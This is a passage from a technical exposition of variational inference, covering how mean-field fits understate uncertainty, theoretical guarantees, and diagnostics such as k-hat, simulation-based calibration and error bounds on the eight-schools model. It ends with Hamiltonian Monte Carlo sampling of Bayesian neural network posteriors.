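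Averaging over q₂ replaces d₂ with its mean, e₂, and turns d₂² into a constant. After completing the square, the best q₁ is

$$q_1(\theta_1) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(d_1 - 0.9\,e_2)^2}{2 \times 0.19}\right).$$

So q₁ is normal with variance 0.19, whatever the shape of q₂, and by the same argument so is q₂. The errors in the two means must satisfy e₁ = 0.9e₂ and e₂ = 0.9e₁, so both are zero. The best factorised fit therefore has the correct means, but its variances are less than a fifth of the true ones.

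For a factorised normal distribution with the right means and variances s₁² and s₂², the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{0.19} - 2 + \ln\frac{0.19}{s_1^2 s_2^2}\right],$$

which at the optimum equals −½ ln 0.19, or 0.83 nats.

The nominal 95% interval for θ₁ from this fit is μ₁ ± 0.85, which contains only 61% of the posterior probability; the exact interval is μ₁ ± 1.96. The fitted variance of 0.19 is the variance of θ₁ given θ₂, so the fit leaves out the uncertainty about each parameter that comes from not knowing the other. For a general correlation ρ, the fitted variance is 1 − ρ². The nominal 95% interval contains 91% of the posterior probability at a correlation of 0.5, but only 22% at 0.99.

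The fit understates the uncertainty of some quantities and overstates that of others. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ has a posterior variance of 3.8, but the fit gives 0.38. The difference θ₁ − θ₂ has a posterior variance of 0.2, and the fit again gives 0.38.

### The direction of the divergence

KL(q‖p) averages the logarithm of q/p over q. It becomes large if q puts probability where p is very small, but regions where q is near zero add almost nothing. The posterior here is a narrow ridge, with a standard deviation of 1.38 along its length and 0.32 across it. A factorised normal distribution with equal variances is round, so if it covers the length of the ridge, it also puts probability on either side, where p is very small. Setting both variances to their true value of 1 would raise KL(q‖p) from 0.83 to 3.43 nats.

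Minimising KL(p‖q), which averages over p instead, penalises q for missing places where p has probability. The best factorised fit then has variances of exactly 1.

| | Both variances 0.19 | Both variances 1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p), in nats | 0.83 | 3.43 |
| KL(p‖q), in nats | 3.43 | 0.83 |
| Posterior probability in the 95% interval for θ₁ | 61% | 95% |
| The same for θ₁ + θ₂ | 46% | 84% |
| The same for θ₁ − θ₂ | 99.3% | almost 100% |

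The second fit is right about each parameter on its own but wrong about combinations of them. Minimising KL(p‖q) over normal distributions with arbitrary correlations would recover the mean and covariance exactly, but it requires averages over the intractable posterior itself. Margossian, Rankin and Saul note in *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (2025) that alternatives to the usual KL(q‖p) are notoriously difficult to optimise.

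### What survives in large samples

More data do not widen the mean-field intervals relative to the posterior. Ten times as many observations in the regression would divide the posterior variances by ten but leave the correlation at 0.9, so the mean-field interval would still hold 61% of the posterior probability. The centre of the fit is much more accurate than its width.

Wang and Blei (2018), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, prove a variational version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Their models have a fixed number of parameters and may also have a local variable for each observation, such as the cluster that a data point belongs to. For each value of the parameters, they replace the log-likelihood with the highest ELBO that a factorised distribution over the local variables can reach. The theorem has three main assumptions, adapted from the ordinary version:

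- The prior density is continuous and positive near the true value, and the second derivative of its logarithm does not grow too fast.
- Tests like those in Schwartz's theorem exist for this variational log-likelihood.
- Near the true value, the variational log-likelihood approaches a quadratic function, whose curvature per observation is a matrix V.

Under mild conditions on the tails of the approximating family, the variational posterior then concentrates at the true value, and its mean is a consistent and asymptotically normal estimate. After n observations, the mean-field posterior is approximately normal with variances 1/(nVᵢᵢ), where Vᵢᵢ is a diagonal entry of V. If the approximating family were instead normal distributions with arbitrary correlations, the variational posterior would have the full covariance V⁻¹/n.

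The regression satisfies all three assumptions if the noise is normal with known variance and the prior is normal. It has no local variables, so the variational log-likelihood is the ordinary one, which is exactly quadratic. If the exact posterior variances are 1/n, each diagonal entry of V is 1/0.19, and the theorem gives mean-field variances of 0.19/n, as derived above. Over repeated data sets, however, the estimate has variance 1/n, so the coverage of the 95% interval is also about 61% and does not improve as n grows. Wang and Blei state in their introduction that the mean-field fit recovers the marginal variances, but their lemma on normal distributions shows that it recovers the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix. The variances implied by that diagonal differ from the marginal variances whenever the parameters are correlated.

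The third assumption is often the hardest to check, because each model with local variables needs its own analysis. Wang and Blei check the assumption for mixture models, generalised linear mixed models (regressions with group effects) and stochastic block models, which describe communities in a network.

An analyst can also use the correct means to repair the variances. Ryan Giordano, Tamara Broderick and Michael Jordan developed a correction that estimates the variances from how the fitted means respond to a small change in the posterior. Suppose we multiply the posterior density by exp(tθ₁) for a small t. The means of θ₁ and θ₂ move by t and 0.9t in both the exact posterior and the mean-field approximation. The rates of change, 1 and 0.9, are the posterior variance of θ₁ and its covariance with θ₂, so the correction is exact in this example.

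Assuming a fixed number of parameters is a serious restriction in machine learning. Yan, Xu and Wang (2025), in *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension*, allow the number of parameters p to grow with the sample size n and give finite-sample bounds. Under eight conditions, mostly on the smoothness and random variation of the variational log-likelihood, the error of the mean-field estimate is of order √(p/n), so the estimate is consistent if p/n goes to zero. The normal approximation requires p³/n to go to zero. With 100 parameters and 10,000 observations, p/n is 0.01, but p³/n is 100.

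The estimate converges to the value that maximises the expected variational log-likelihood, which need not be the true value. For mixtures of normal clusters with equal weights, Yan and colleagues prove that the two values are the same, apart from the labelling of the clusters, but they acknowledge that most of their conditions are difficult to verify even for this model, so they used simulations instead. With two clusters in 50 dimensions and 5,000 observations, the squared error per dimension, summed over both cluster centres, was 0.0008, about what averaging 2,500 correctly labelled points in each cluster would give. The simulations tested only the accuracy of the estimates, not the widths of the intervals.

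### What symmetry recovers exactly

Other theorems depend only on the shape of the posterior, so they hold without a large sample or a true parameter value. Charles Margossian and Lawrence Saul first proved them for log-concave posteriors, whose log density is concave. They and Isaac Rankin then extended the results to posteriors with heavier tails.

Suppose the posterior density is constant on ellipses of one shape around a common centre, and falls steadily outwards. Suppose also that the members of the approximating family have this kind of symmetry, as normal distributions do. Margossian and colleagues prove that the best fit then has the right mean, even if the family is factorised. If the family allows arbitrary correlations, the fit has the right correlations too. But its covariance matrix is right only up to a scale factor, which can be arbitrarily small or large, so they caution that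 these results do not guarantee adequate measures of uncertainty.

The Gaussian example meets the assumptions of the result on the mean, and the factorised fit recovers the mean. The result on correlations does not apply to that fit, because a factorised family excludes correlations. A less trivial test used a two-dimensional Student-t posterior, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.7. Factorised normal fits recovered its mean, and normal fits that allowed correlations recovered the 0.7. Both results held for every divergence tested, but each divergence gave a different variance.

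Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk (2026) derive such results from one general argument in *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference*. If a transformation leaves the posterior unchanged and turns every member of the family into another member, applying it to the best fit does not change the divergence from the posterior, so the transformed fit is also a best fit. If the best fit is unique, the transformation must leave it unchanged, so the fit shares the posterior's symmetry and any statistic whose value that symmetry fixes. The theorem also requires that two distributions with the same value of the statistic still agree on it after the transformation, which holds for means and covariances.

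In the Gaussian example, reflecting every point through the centre leaves the posterior unchanged and keeps factorised distributions factorised. The reflection leaves only the centre in place, so the fit must have the right mean. Swapping d₁ and d₂ also meets both conditions, but it only forces the two fitted variances to equal each other. Both are 0.19, while both posterior variances are 1. Recovering the correlation depends on transformations that slide points along the elliptical contours of the posterior. These turn most factorised distributions into correlated ones, so the theorem does not apply to them when the fit is restricted to the mean-field family.

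The assumption of a single best fit is essential. If the posterior consists of two well-separated normal peaks of equal size, reflection through the midpoint leaves it unchanged, but a narrow normal distribution fits best on one of the peaks, so its mean is far from the posterior mean. Marks and colleagues construct a similar case on a sphere, with a target distribution that is symmetric about an axis. One parameter controls how far the distribution's probability moves from the pole into a ring around the axis. The best fit points along the axis when this parameter is below a threshold, but above the threshold there is a circle of equally good fits, none of which has the right axis.

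Real posteriors are rarely exactly symmetric. Margossian and colleagues show that the error in the mean returns when the posterior is skewed, and that its size depends on the skewness and the divergence. They also prove a version of the symmetry result for posteriors that are symmetric in only some of their parameters, as can happen in hierarchical models, where one parameter controls the spread of others. Marks and colleagues leave approximate symmetry to future work.

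### What richer families buy

One remedy is to allow some dependence in the approximating family. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Theory and computation for structured variational inference*, study star-shaped families, in which all the other parameters can depend on one root parameter but are independent of each other once the root is fixed. In a hierarchical model, the root might be the mean of a group of coefficients.

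Their bound on the KL gap depends on the interactions (mixed second derivatives of the log posterior) between the non-root parameters. Interactions with the root do not add to it. The bound requires the negative log posterior to curve more strongly in the direction of the root than the root's interactions with the other parameters can offset. With θ₁ as the root, the Gaussian example has a curvature of 5.26 in each direction and an interaction of 4.74. It meets the condition because 5.26 − 4.74²/5.26 = 1 is positive. Since there is only one non-root parameter, the bound is zero and the star-shaped fit is exact, removing the whole gap of 0.83 nats. If we add a third parameter whose correlation with θ₂ is 0.3 once θ₁ is fixed, the gap is 0.05 nats.

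Bounds of this type can be very loose. For the mean-field family, Sheng and colleagues cite an earlier bound by Daniel Lacker and colleagues, which divides the squared interactions by the square of the smallest curvature in any direction. In the Gaussian example, this bound is 81 nats, nearly a hundred times the true gap. Such a bound shows which interactions matter but would be of little use as a certificate for this fit.

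Zhong, Mukherjee and Sen (2025), in *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions*, found a network model in which a small change to the variational family makes a large difference. Each of n people can belong to several groups. For every ordered pair, the model draws a hidden group label for each person, and the two labels determine the probability of a link.

Suppose two groups are equally likely, and links have probability 0.1 within a group and 0.9 between groups. Once a link is observed, the posterior for a single pair gives probability 0.45 to each combination of different labels and 0.05 to each combination of equal ones. The best factorised distribution is about 0.5 nats from this posterior. Zhong and colleagues prove that in one such case, when each label has a separate factor, the KL gap divided by n² stays above a positive constant, however large the network.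 The gap divided by n² goes to zero if the family has a joint factor for the two labels of each pair and the number of groups grows more slowly than n.

This result holds for any observed network, including one that the model could not plausibly have generated. But it covers only the average gap per variable. The total gap can still grow with the network, and a small average does not guarantee an accurate interval for any particular person.

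Semi-implicit families are more flexible because they form complicated distributions by averaging simple ones over a hidden random variable z. In the Gaussian example, z can be standard normal, with θ₁ and θ₂ drawn independently given z from Gaussians with means μ₁ + √0.9 z and μ₂ + √0.9 z and variances of 0.1. Averaged over z, the parameters have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, as required.

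Plummer (2025), in *From Tail Universality to Bernstein—von Mises*, proves that semi-implicit families can come arbitrarily close to a posterior if they can approximate any density on a bounded region and their tails are heavy enough. If the posterior has heavier tails than every member of the family, KL(p‖q) stays above a positive limit however large the family becomes. Some restricted designs also fail to represent posteriors with several branches. Even when the family contains a good approximation, training must still find it. Because the density of a semi-implicit distribution is an integral, training in practice uses an estimate of the ELBO from K random draws. Assuming that the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, Plummer proves that the maximisers of the estimated objective approach those of the true one as K and the sample grow.

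### When the optimiser finds the best fit

A program can miss the best member of the family even when theorems guarantee that member's quality. In the Gaussian example, alternating the two updates from the derivation sets each variance to its optimal value within the family at its first update, and every update multiplies the remaining error in the means by 0.9. Reducing that error a hundredfold takes 44 updates, or 459 if the correlation is 0.99.

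Most general-purpose software instead follows the gradient of the ELBO, estimated from random draws, a method called black-box variational inference. For normal approximations, we can write θ = m + Cε, where ε is a vector of independent standard normal variables, m is the mean and C is a lower triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries. Up to a constant, the objective is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(m, C) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\log p(m + C\varepsilon,\, y)] + \sum_i \ln C_{ii}.$$

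If the posterior is log-concave, the first term is concave in m and C, because θ depends on them linearly. The logarithms are also concave, so every local maximum of the ELBO is a global maximum. The same argument applies to factorised fits, for which C is diagonal.

Concavity alone does not guarantee that a gradient method converges. In the Gaussian example, the curvature of the ELBO with respect to the means ranges from 0.53 along the ridge to 10 across it. Gradient ascent would diverge with a step size above 0.2, and with a step size of 0.1 it takes 86 steps to reduce the error along the ridge a hundredfold. The gradient of ln Cᵢᵢ also grows without limit as Cᵢᵢ approaches zero, so an algorithm has to keep the scales away from zero or handle that term separately. Stochastic gradients generally require step sizes that shrink over time because they are noisy.

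Justin Domke et al. and Kyurae Kim et al. published convergence analyses of black-box variational inference in 2023. Sheng et al. describe strong log-concavity as a standard assumption in the theory of variational inference. This assumption requires the curvature of the negative log posterior to stay above a positive constant in every direction. Logistic regression with a normal prior satisfies it, and its curvature also has an upper limit, which helps in choosing the step size. Poisson regression, a common model for counts, satisfies it with the same prior, but its curvature has no upper limit.

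A further problem is that star-shaped families are not convex, so Sheng and colleagues describe each member by a map that transforms a standard normal distribution into it. These maps form a convex set, and for a log-concave posterior the optimisation over them is convex. Their algorithm applies gradient descent to a finite set of parameters that describe the maps. They prove that it gets close to the best fit, under stronger conditions than their approximation bound requires.

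Neural networks violate log-concavity because different weights can produce the same function. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂. Suppose that both weights have standard normal priors, and that ten observations at input 1 all equal 1, with a noise variance of 1. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

$$-\frac{w_1^2 + w_2^2}{2} - 5(1 - w_1 w_2)^2.$$

The log posterior equals −1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the network fits the data perfectly. If the posterior were log-concave, its log would be at least −1 at the midpoint, (0, 0), but it is −5 there. In larger networks, swapping two hidden units along with their weights also leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the original and swapped weights makes the two units identical, and the resulting network generally fits worse.

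Without log-concavity, gradient methods are generally guaranteed only to approach a point where the gradient is close to zero, which may be a poor fit. Sheng and colleagues also cite a result that mean-field inference can then collapse onto one of several peaks. In the tiny network, this would approximate the posterior over weights very poorly, since half the probability lies around the other peak. The predictions could still be good, because both peaks represent the same functions. The exact posterior mean of the weights is (0, 0), which makes the network output zero for every input.

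## The eight-schools model and tests of a variational fit

Usually no theorem guarantees the accuracy of the approximation an analyst gets from variational inference. The software can miss the best fit even in easy cases. In *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026) found a persistent error of about 5% in the standard deviation when they used PyMC's defaults on a one-dimensional normal posterior. Statisticians have developed several checks for a finished fit and often try them on a small data set about exam coaching.

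### Eight schools and a funnel

Rubin (1981), in *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*, analysed experiments that tested special coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, in eight high schools. Scores on the verbal part range from 200 to 800, with a standard deviation of about 100. According to bayesmeta's *8-schools example data*, there was no prior reason to believe that any programme was more effective than another. The estimated effects ran from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18, so the differences between schools could easily be due to chance.

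The usual model treats the eight true effects as draws from one normal distribution:

$$\mu \sim N(0, 5), \quad \tau \sim \text{half-Cauchy}(0, 5), \quad \theta_n \sim N(\mu, \tau), \quad y_n \sim N(\theta_n, \sigma_n).$$

The second number in each normal distribution is a standard deviation. Here μ is the average effect of coaching, τ is the spread of the true effects, θₙ is the true effect at school n, and yₙ is the school's own estimate of that effect, with standard error σₙ. The half-Cauchy prior covers positive values and has a heavy tail. Because the schools share μ and τ, the model's estimate of each θₙ moves towards the others. In a case study from the developers of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, the school with an estimate of 28 points has a posterior mean of only about 6.

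The difficulty comes from τ. Take a school with a standard error of 10. For given μ and τ, the posterior standard deviation of its effect is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/100 + 1/\tau^2}},$$

which is 7.1 points at τ = 10, 1.0 at τ = 1 and 0.1 at τ = 0.1. A plot of the effect against log τ therefore looks like a funnel, wide at the top and extremely narrow at the bottom. The density in the neck is very high. Each of the eight effects contributes a factor of 1/τ, so near the bottom, halving τ multiplies the peak density by 256.

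A mean-field fit must use the same width for θₙ at every value of τ. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) found that such a fit overestimated the posterior standard deviations of all eight effects, whereas mean-field fits usually underestimate them. The fit put too little probability in the neck, where τ is small, so its values of τ were too large, and a larger τ allows the effects to vary more.

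The remedy is to write each effect as θₙ = μ + τzₙ, where zₙ has a standard normal prior, and fit μ, τ and the zₙ instead. This is called the non-centred version, and the original is called the centred one. Both describe the same distribution of effects and data. But for the school above, the posterior standard deviation of zₙ falls only from 1.0 to 0.71 as τ rises from 0.1 to 10, so a single width is nearly right throughout. Converting draws of μ, τ and zₙ back into effects then produces a funnel.

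This works because the data provide little information about each school. If the standard errors were 1 and τ plausibly lay between 5 and 20, the centred version would be better, because the standard deviation of θₙ would stay close to 1 while that of zₙ would vary from 0.20 to 0.05.

The funnel also causes problems for MCMC. In the Stan case study, a run of 10,000 draws from the centred version overestimated the mean of log τ, although a standard convergence statistic showed no problem. About 3% of the steps did trigger a warning specific to Stan's algorithm.

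### Importance weights and k-hat

The check that Yao and colleagues propose compares the fit q with the posterior at points drawn from q:

1. Draw a sample θ₁, …, θ_S from q.
2. For each draw, compute the importance ratio r = p(θ, y)/q(θ). This is the ratio of the posterior density to the fitted density, multiplied by the unknown constant p(y).
3. Take the largest ratios, about 95 of them for a sample of 1,000, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution.
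4. Report its estimated shape parameter, k-hat. The constant p(y) does not affect it.
5. If k-hat is below 0.7, treat the fit as usable and improve its estimates by weighting the draws. Otherwise, warn the user.

A large ratio marks a place where the posterior has much more probability than the fit. If a few such ratios dominate, weighting the draws cannot correct the fit. The shape k describes how heavy the tail of the ratios is. The ratios have finite moments only up to order 1/k, so their variance is finite if k is below 0.5. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) reports that weighted estimates remain useful up to a k of about 0.7 and become unreliable above it. This threshold is a rule of thumb, based partly on simulations.

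The previous section's example of two correlated parameters helps interpret the threshold. For a mean-field fit to a normal posterior with correlation ρ, the average of rᵃ is finite exactly when a is below 1/ρ, so k equals ρ. The fit at correlation 0.9 therefore has k = 0.9 and fails. At the threshold, ρ = 0.7, the fit's nominal 95% interval for each parameter contains 84% of the posterior probability, so a fit that just passes can still be overconfident if the weights are not applied.

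For the eight-schools model, Yao and colleagues obtained a k-hat of 1.00 for the centred version and 0.64 for the non-centred one. By this check, the first fit fails and the second is imperfect but usable. A high k-hat can also indicate that the optimiser stopped too early. In a regression with 100 coefficients, k-hat was 0.61 with a strict stopping rule and 4.4 with the default one. For a cancer data set with 7,129 features and 72 observations, k-hat was 9.8.

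Held-out prediction did not work as a test of the variational fit. In a logistic regression, increasing the correlation between inputs made the variational fit worse, but its predictions scored better because the prediction task had become easier.

Every draw comes from q, so k-hat contains no information about regions that q never reaches. Yao and colleagues give the example of a posterior with 80% of its probability in a narrow peak at 0 and 20% in another at 3. A normal distribution fitted to this posterior covers only one peak, say the one at 0. The posterior density is then 0.8 times the fitted density at practically every draw, so the ratios are constant and k-hat is 0, a perfect score. Starting the optimiser from several widely separated points may reveal the other peak.

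A fit can also have a low k-hat but the wrong shape. For the correlated posterior above, the wider mean-field fit, with both variances equal to 1, has a k of only 0.47, although it leaves out a correlation of 0.9. Conversely, the posterior means can be accurate when k-hat is high, especially with many parameters.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration, which the first section mentioned as a test for software errors, can also test a variational fitting procedure. The analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a data set from it, fits the model, and takes L draws from the fitted distribution. The rank of the true value is the number of draws below it. If the fit is the exact posterior, the true value and the L draws come from the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to L is equally likely. The analyst repeats this many times and plots a histogram of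 the ranks.

The histogram's shape indicates the kind of error. Fits that are too narrow push the ranks towards both ends, fits that are too wide push them towards the middle, and biased fits tilt the histogram to one side. If every fit were as narrow as the mean-field fit at correlation 0.9, 39% of the ranks would fall in the outer 5% of the range.

In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Sean Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated data sets and 100 draws per fit. They found a strong bias in an automatic variational method on a simple linear regression, where Stan's MCMC sampler passed the test. The sampler was biased on the centred eight-schools model, but they found no bias on the non-centred one.

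Variational fits rarely have exactly the right width, so Yao and colleagues test only whether the histogram is symmetric, which checks the centre of the fit. For the eight schools, the fits overestimate τ on average in the centred version and underestimate it in the non-centred version, which had passed the k-hat check.

The test adds computation because it requires a new fit for every simulated data set. It also averages over the prior, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a procedure that fails only in a small region may pass. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) recommends separate checks for different regions, which help reveal errors that cancel when pooled.

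An even simpler procedure, which ignores the data and always returns the prior, can pass. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) points out that this procedure's intervals would have perfect coverage. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) proposed also ranking the log-likelihood, which exposes the procedure because the true parameters tend to explain the simulated data better than draws from the prior do.

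Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapt the test to the observed data. They draw parameter values from the fitted posterior instead of the prior, simulate new data from each, and refit the model to the observed and simulated data together. The ranks should again be uniform.

They compared the two tests on a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations, fitted with MCMC. The ordinary test, with 500 simulations from the prior, found no problem in either the centred or the non-centred version. They then conditioned on a data set with widely spread groups and precise measurements, and the non-centred version failed. With similar groups and noisy measurements, which is closer to the eight schools, the centred version failed. The ordinary test missed both failures because each occurs in only a small part of the prior.

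A procedure that fails the ordinary test can also pass the conditional one. In a model of hare and lynx populations, the ordinary test indicated a problem that disappeared near the observed data. The 500 conditional fits took 2.5 hours, while 250 ordinary fits took 6.5 hours.

The conditional test can fail to detect a missed peak because it draws its "true" values from the procedure under test. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a biased procedure would stay consistent when it receives more data, but the tiny network of the previous section shows how this can happen. Its posterior has one peak with positive weights and an identical one with negative weights. An optimiser that always starts near the positive peak would draw positive weights, simulate data from them and find the positive peak again, so the ranks would not reveal the missing half of the posterior. The ordinary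 test would reveal it, because half of its true values have negative weights.

### Correcting the fit

Simulations can also help adjust a fit. Cai and colleagues stretch or shrink the draws around their mean by a factor chosen so that, over many simulated data sets, the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. For the mean-field fit at correlation 0.9, the factor would be 2.29, which would make the intervals for each parameter exactly right. The correlation would still be missing, so the intervals for the sum and difference of the two parameters would be wrong.

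Rescaling cannot repair a variational fit that has collapsed to a single point. *Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) includes simulations modelled on a study of crime rates. The variational fit was a single point at zero every time, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. The paper's correction raised their coverage to 94.8%. In simulations modelled on economic growth, it raised coverage from about 2% to about 91%, still below the intended 95%.

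Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, aim for coverage at every parameter value rather than on average over the prior. This would address the low coverage at unusual parameter values in the first section's normal example. Their guarantee requires a correct model of the data but not a correct prior.

### Provable error bounds

None of these checks bounds the error in a posterior mean or standard deviation. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) derive such bounds in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*. They first prove that a small KL divergence from the fit to the posterior is not enough to bound these errors. In one of their examples, the divergence stays below 0.9 nats, but the error in the mean can be arbitrarily many posterior standard deviations.

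Another example fits a standard normal to a Student-t posterior with 2.1 degrees of freedom. The posterior variance is 21 and the fitted variance is 1, but the KL divergence is less than 0.12 nats. The fit's nominal 95% interval is much less wrong than its variance, as it contains about 82% of the posterior probability. A small KL divergence limits errors in probabilities, by Pinsker's inequality, but a little probability very far away can change a mean or variance enormously.

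Huggins and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart two distributions place their probability. Its W₂ version is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability can be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If W₂ is at most ε, the two means differ by at most ε, and so do the two standard deviations of each parameter.

Nobody can usually compute this distance directly, but two bounds on log p(y) limit it. The ELBO is a lower bound, and an upper bound is

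$$\mathrm{CUBO}(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \mathbb{E}_q\left[\left(\frac{p(\theta,y)}{q(\theta)}\right)^2\right].$$

If δ = 2(CUBO − ELBO), then

$$W_2(q, p) \le C\,(e^{\delta} - 1)^{1/4},$$

where p is the posterior and C is twice the fourth root of the fit's fourth moment around its best centre. The constant C supplies the scale, which neither bound on log p(y) contains.

Huggins and colleagues tested the method on the ten-parameter eight-schools model and used a long MCMC run as the reference. They fitted factorised Student-t distributions by minimising the CUBO, so their k-hat values differ from those of Yao and colleagues.

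| | Centred | Non-centred |
|---|---|---|
| k-hat | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| δ, in nats | 14 | 1.6 |
| Bound on W₂ | 983 | 15 |
| Actual error in the means | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Actual error in the standard deviations | 1.1 | 0.03 |

The bounds rank the two versions correctly, but even the tighter one is about a hundred times the actual error in the means. It also exceeds the overall scale of the posterior, which the paper reports as 9.7, so it is too loose to guarantee anything useful about the schools. Part of the gap is unavoidable because W₂ measures every difference between the distributions, not just the difference in means. Weighting the draws reduced the error in the means from 0.14 to 0.04.

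The bounds were more informative in a regression with two parameters and 25 observations. A fit that allowed correlation had a bound of 0.39, while the actual error in the means was 0.01 and the posterior scale was 0.93. A factorised fit missed a strong correlation. Its k-hat was 0.34, low enough to suggest a good fit, but δ was 4.9 and the bound on W₂ was 8.4, both large enough to signal a problem.

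The inequality is proved for the exact CUBO and ELBO, but a program estimates both from draws. The CUBO is especially hard to estimate because it averages squared ratios, which a few extreme values can dominate. Huggins and colleagues therefore tell users to distrust the bound if k-hat is above 0.7. They note that standard inequalities can turn the estimates into upper bounds that hold with high probability, but only if there is some limit on how extreme the ratios can be.

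For example, if the fit to the posterior with two peaks covers only the peak at 0, every ratio in a practical sample equals 0.8p(y). The estimated CUBO and ELBO are then equal, so the estimated error bound is zero. But if each peak has a standard deviation of 0.2, the exact δ is at least 221 nats, nearly all of it from a region that no feasible number of draws would reach.

A k-hat of 1.00 or a lopsided rank histogram is good evidence against a fit, since an accurate fit would rarely produce either. Passing these tests is much weaker evidence that a fit is good, because a bad fit can also pass. Proving that a fit is good requires some knowledge of the posterior where no draw has landed. Log-concavity would provide some of this knowledge by ruling out a second peak, and an analyst can sometimes prove it from the model's formula. The centred eight-schools posterior is not log-concave, because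 its density grows without limit in the neck of the funnel.

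## Neural network posteriors sampled at great expense

Bayesian neural networks have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. For years, researchers could only approximate the posterior distribution crudely, so when these networks performed poorly, it was hard to tell whether the approximation or the posterior itself was the cause. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to find out by using far more computation than any practical project could justify.

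### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The basic MCMC program from the first section proposes a random step and accepts or rejects it. With hundreds of thousands of weights, almost every random step of useful length leads to much less probable weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the log posterior to find distant points that are about as probable as the current one. It treats the negative log posterior as the height of a landscape, so probable weights lie in the valleys.

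1. Place a ball at the current weights and push it in a random direction.
2. Simulate its frictionless motion for a fixed time, in many small steps.
3. Compare the ball's total energy at the start and the end. True motion would conserve it, but the simulation has small errors, so accept the end point with a probability that corrects for them. Otherwise, stay at the old weights.
4. Repeat with a new push.

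Every small step requires a gradient over the whole training set, whereas ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch, here 80 images.

The main experiment sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers and roughly 270,000 weights. The training data were 40,960 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each HMC sample took 70,248 gradient steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Izmailov and colleagues ran three separate chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 of each. The whole computation was equivalent to over 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network. They also sampled posteriors for a classifier of film reviews and for small regression networks.

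Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence with R-hat, a statistic that compares the spread of the pooled samples from all chains to the spread within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains cover the same region. For the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, 91% of the R-hat values were below 1.1, but some individual weights had very large values. The large values for weights are less worrying than they seem because different weights can produce the same function, as in the tiny network with two identical peaks. Still, one chain and the other two combined chose the same class for only 94% of test images, so even this reference is somewhat noisy. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out an undiscovered region with most of the posterior probability.

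### Better on familiar images, worse on corrupted ones

They compared HMC with several methods that need less computation. One was a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of 50 networks trained separately from different random starting points. Another was stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to SGD so that its path roughly samples the posterior. The corrupted test images had 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, at five intensities.

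| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same answer as HMC, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between chains) |
| Single network (SGD) | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

On clean images, HMC was the most accurate. Deep ensembles, which many researchers regard as a non-Bayesian method, matched HMC's predictions better than mean-field variational inference did.

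The single network was badly overconfident. HMC was underconfident, meaning its confidence was lower than its accuracy, and deep ensembles and mean-field inference were the best calibrated. HMC's miscalibration does not contradict the theorem that exact posteriors are calibrated on average over the prior, because the theorem assumes that the prior and likelihood generated the data. That assumption is implausible here, since it would mean that a ResNet with random weights produced the CIFAR-10 labels.

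HMC lost its advantage on corrupted images, where it matched the single network on average and did worse at high intensities. Under the strongest pixelation, which still left the pictures recognisable to a person, HMC's accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network.

Lower accuracy would matter less if the posterior's confidence also fell when its predictions were unreliable. HMC's confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers slightly better than a deep ensemble's did, though much worse than a specialised detector. But in later experiments with a smaller network, HMC was much worse calibrated than deep ensembles under heavy corruption.

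### A pixel that is always dark

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to directions in which the training inputs never vary. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (zero). The weights attached to these pixels never affect a prediction on the training set, so the data provide no information about those weights.

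For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1. Both weights have standard normal priors. In 99 training examples, x₁ is always 1 or −1, while x₂, the dark pixel, is always 0. The posterior of w₁ has variance 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. Suppose its mean is 1. Because x₂ is always 0, w₂ doesn't affect the likelihood, so its posterior is the same as its prior.

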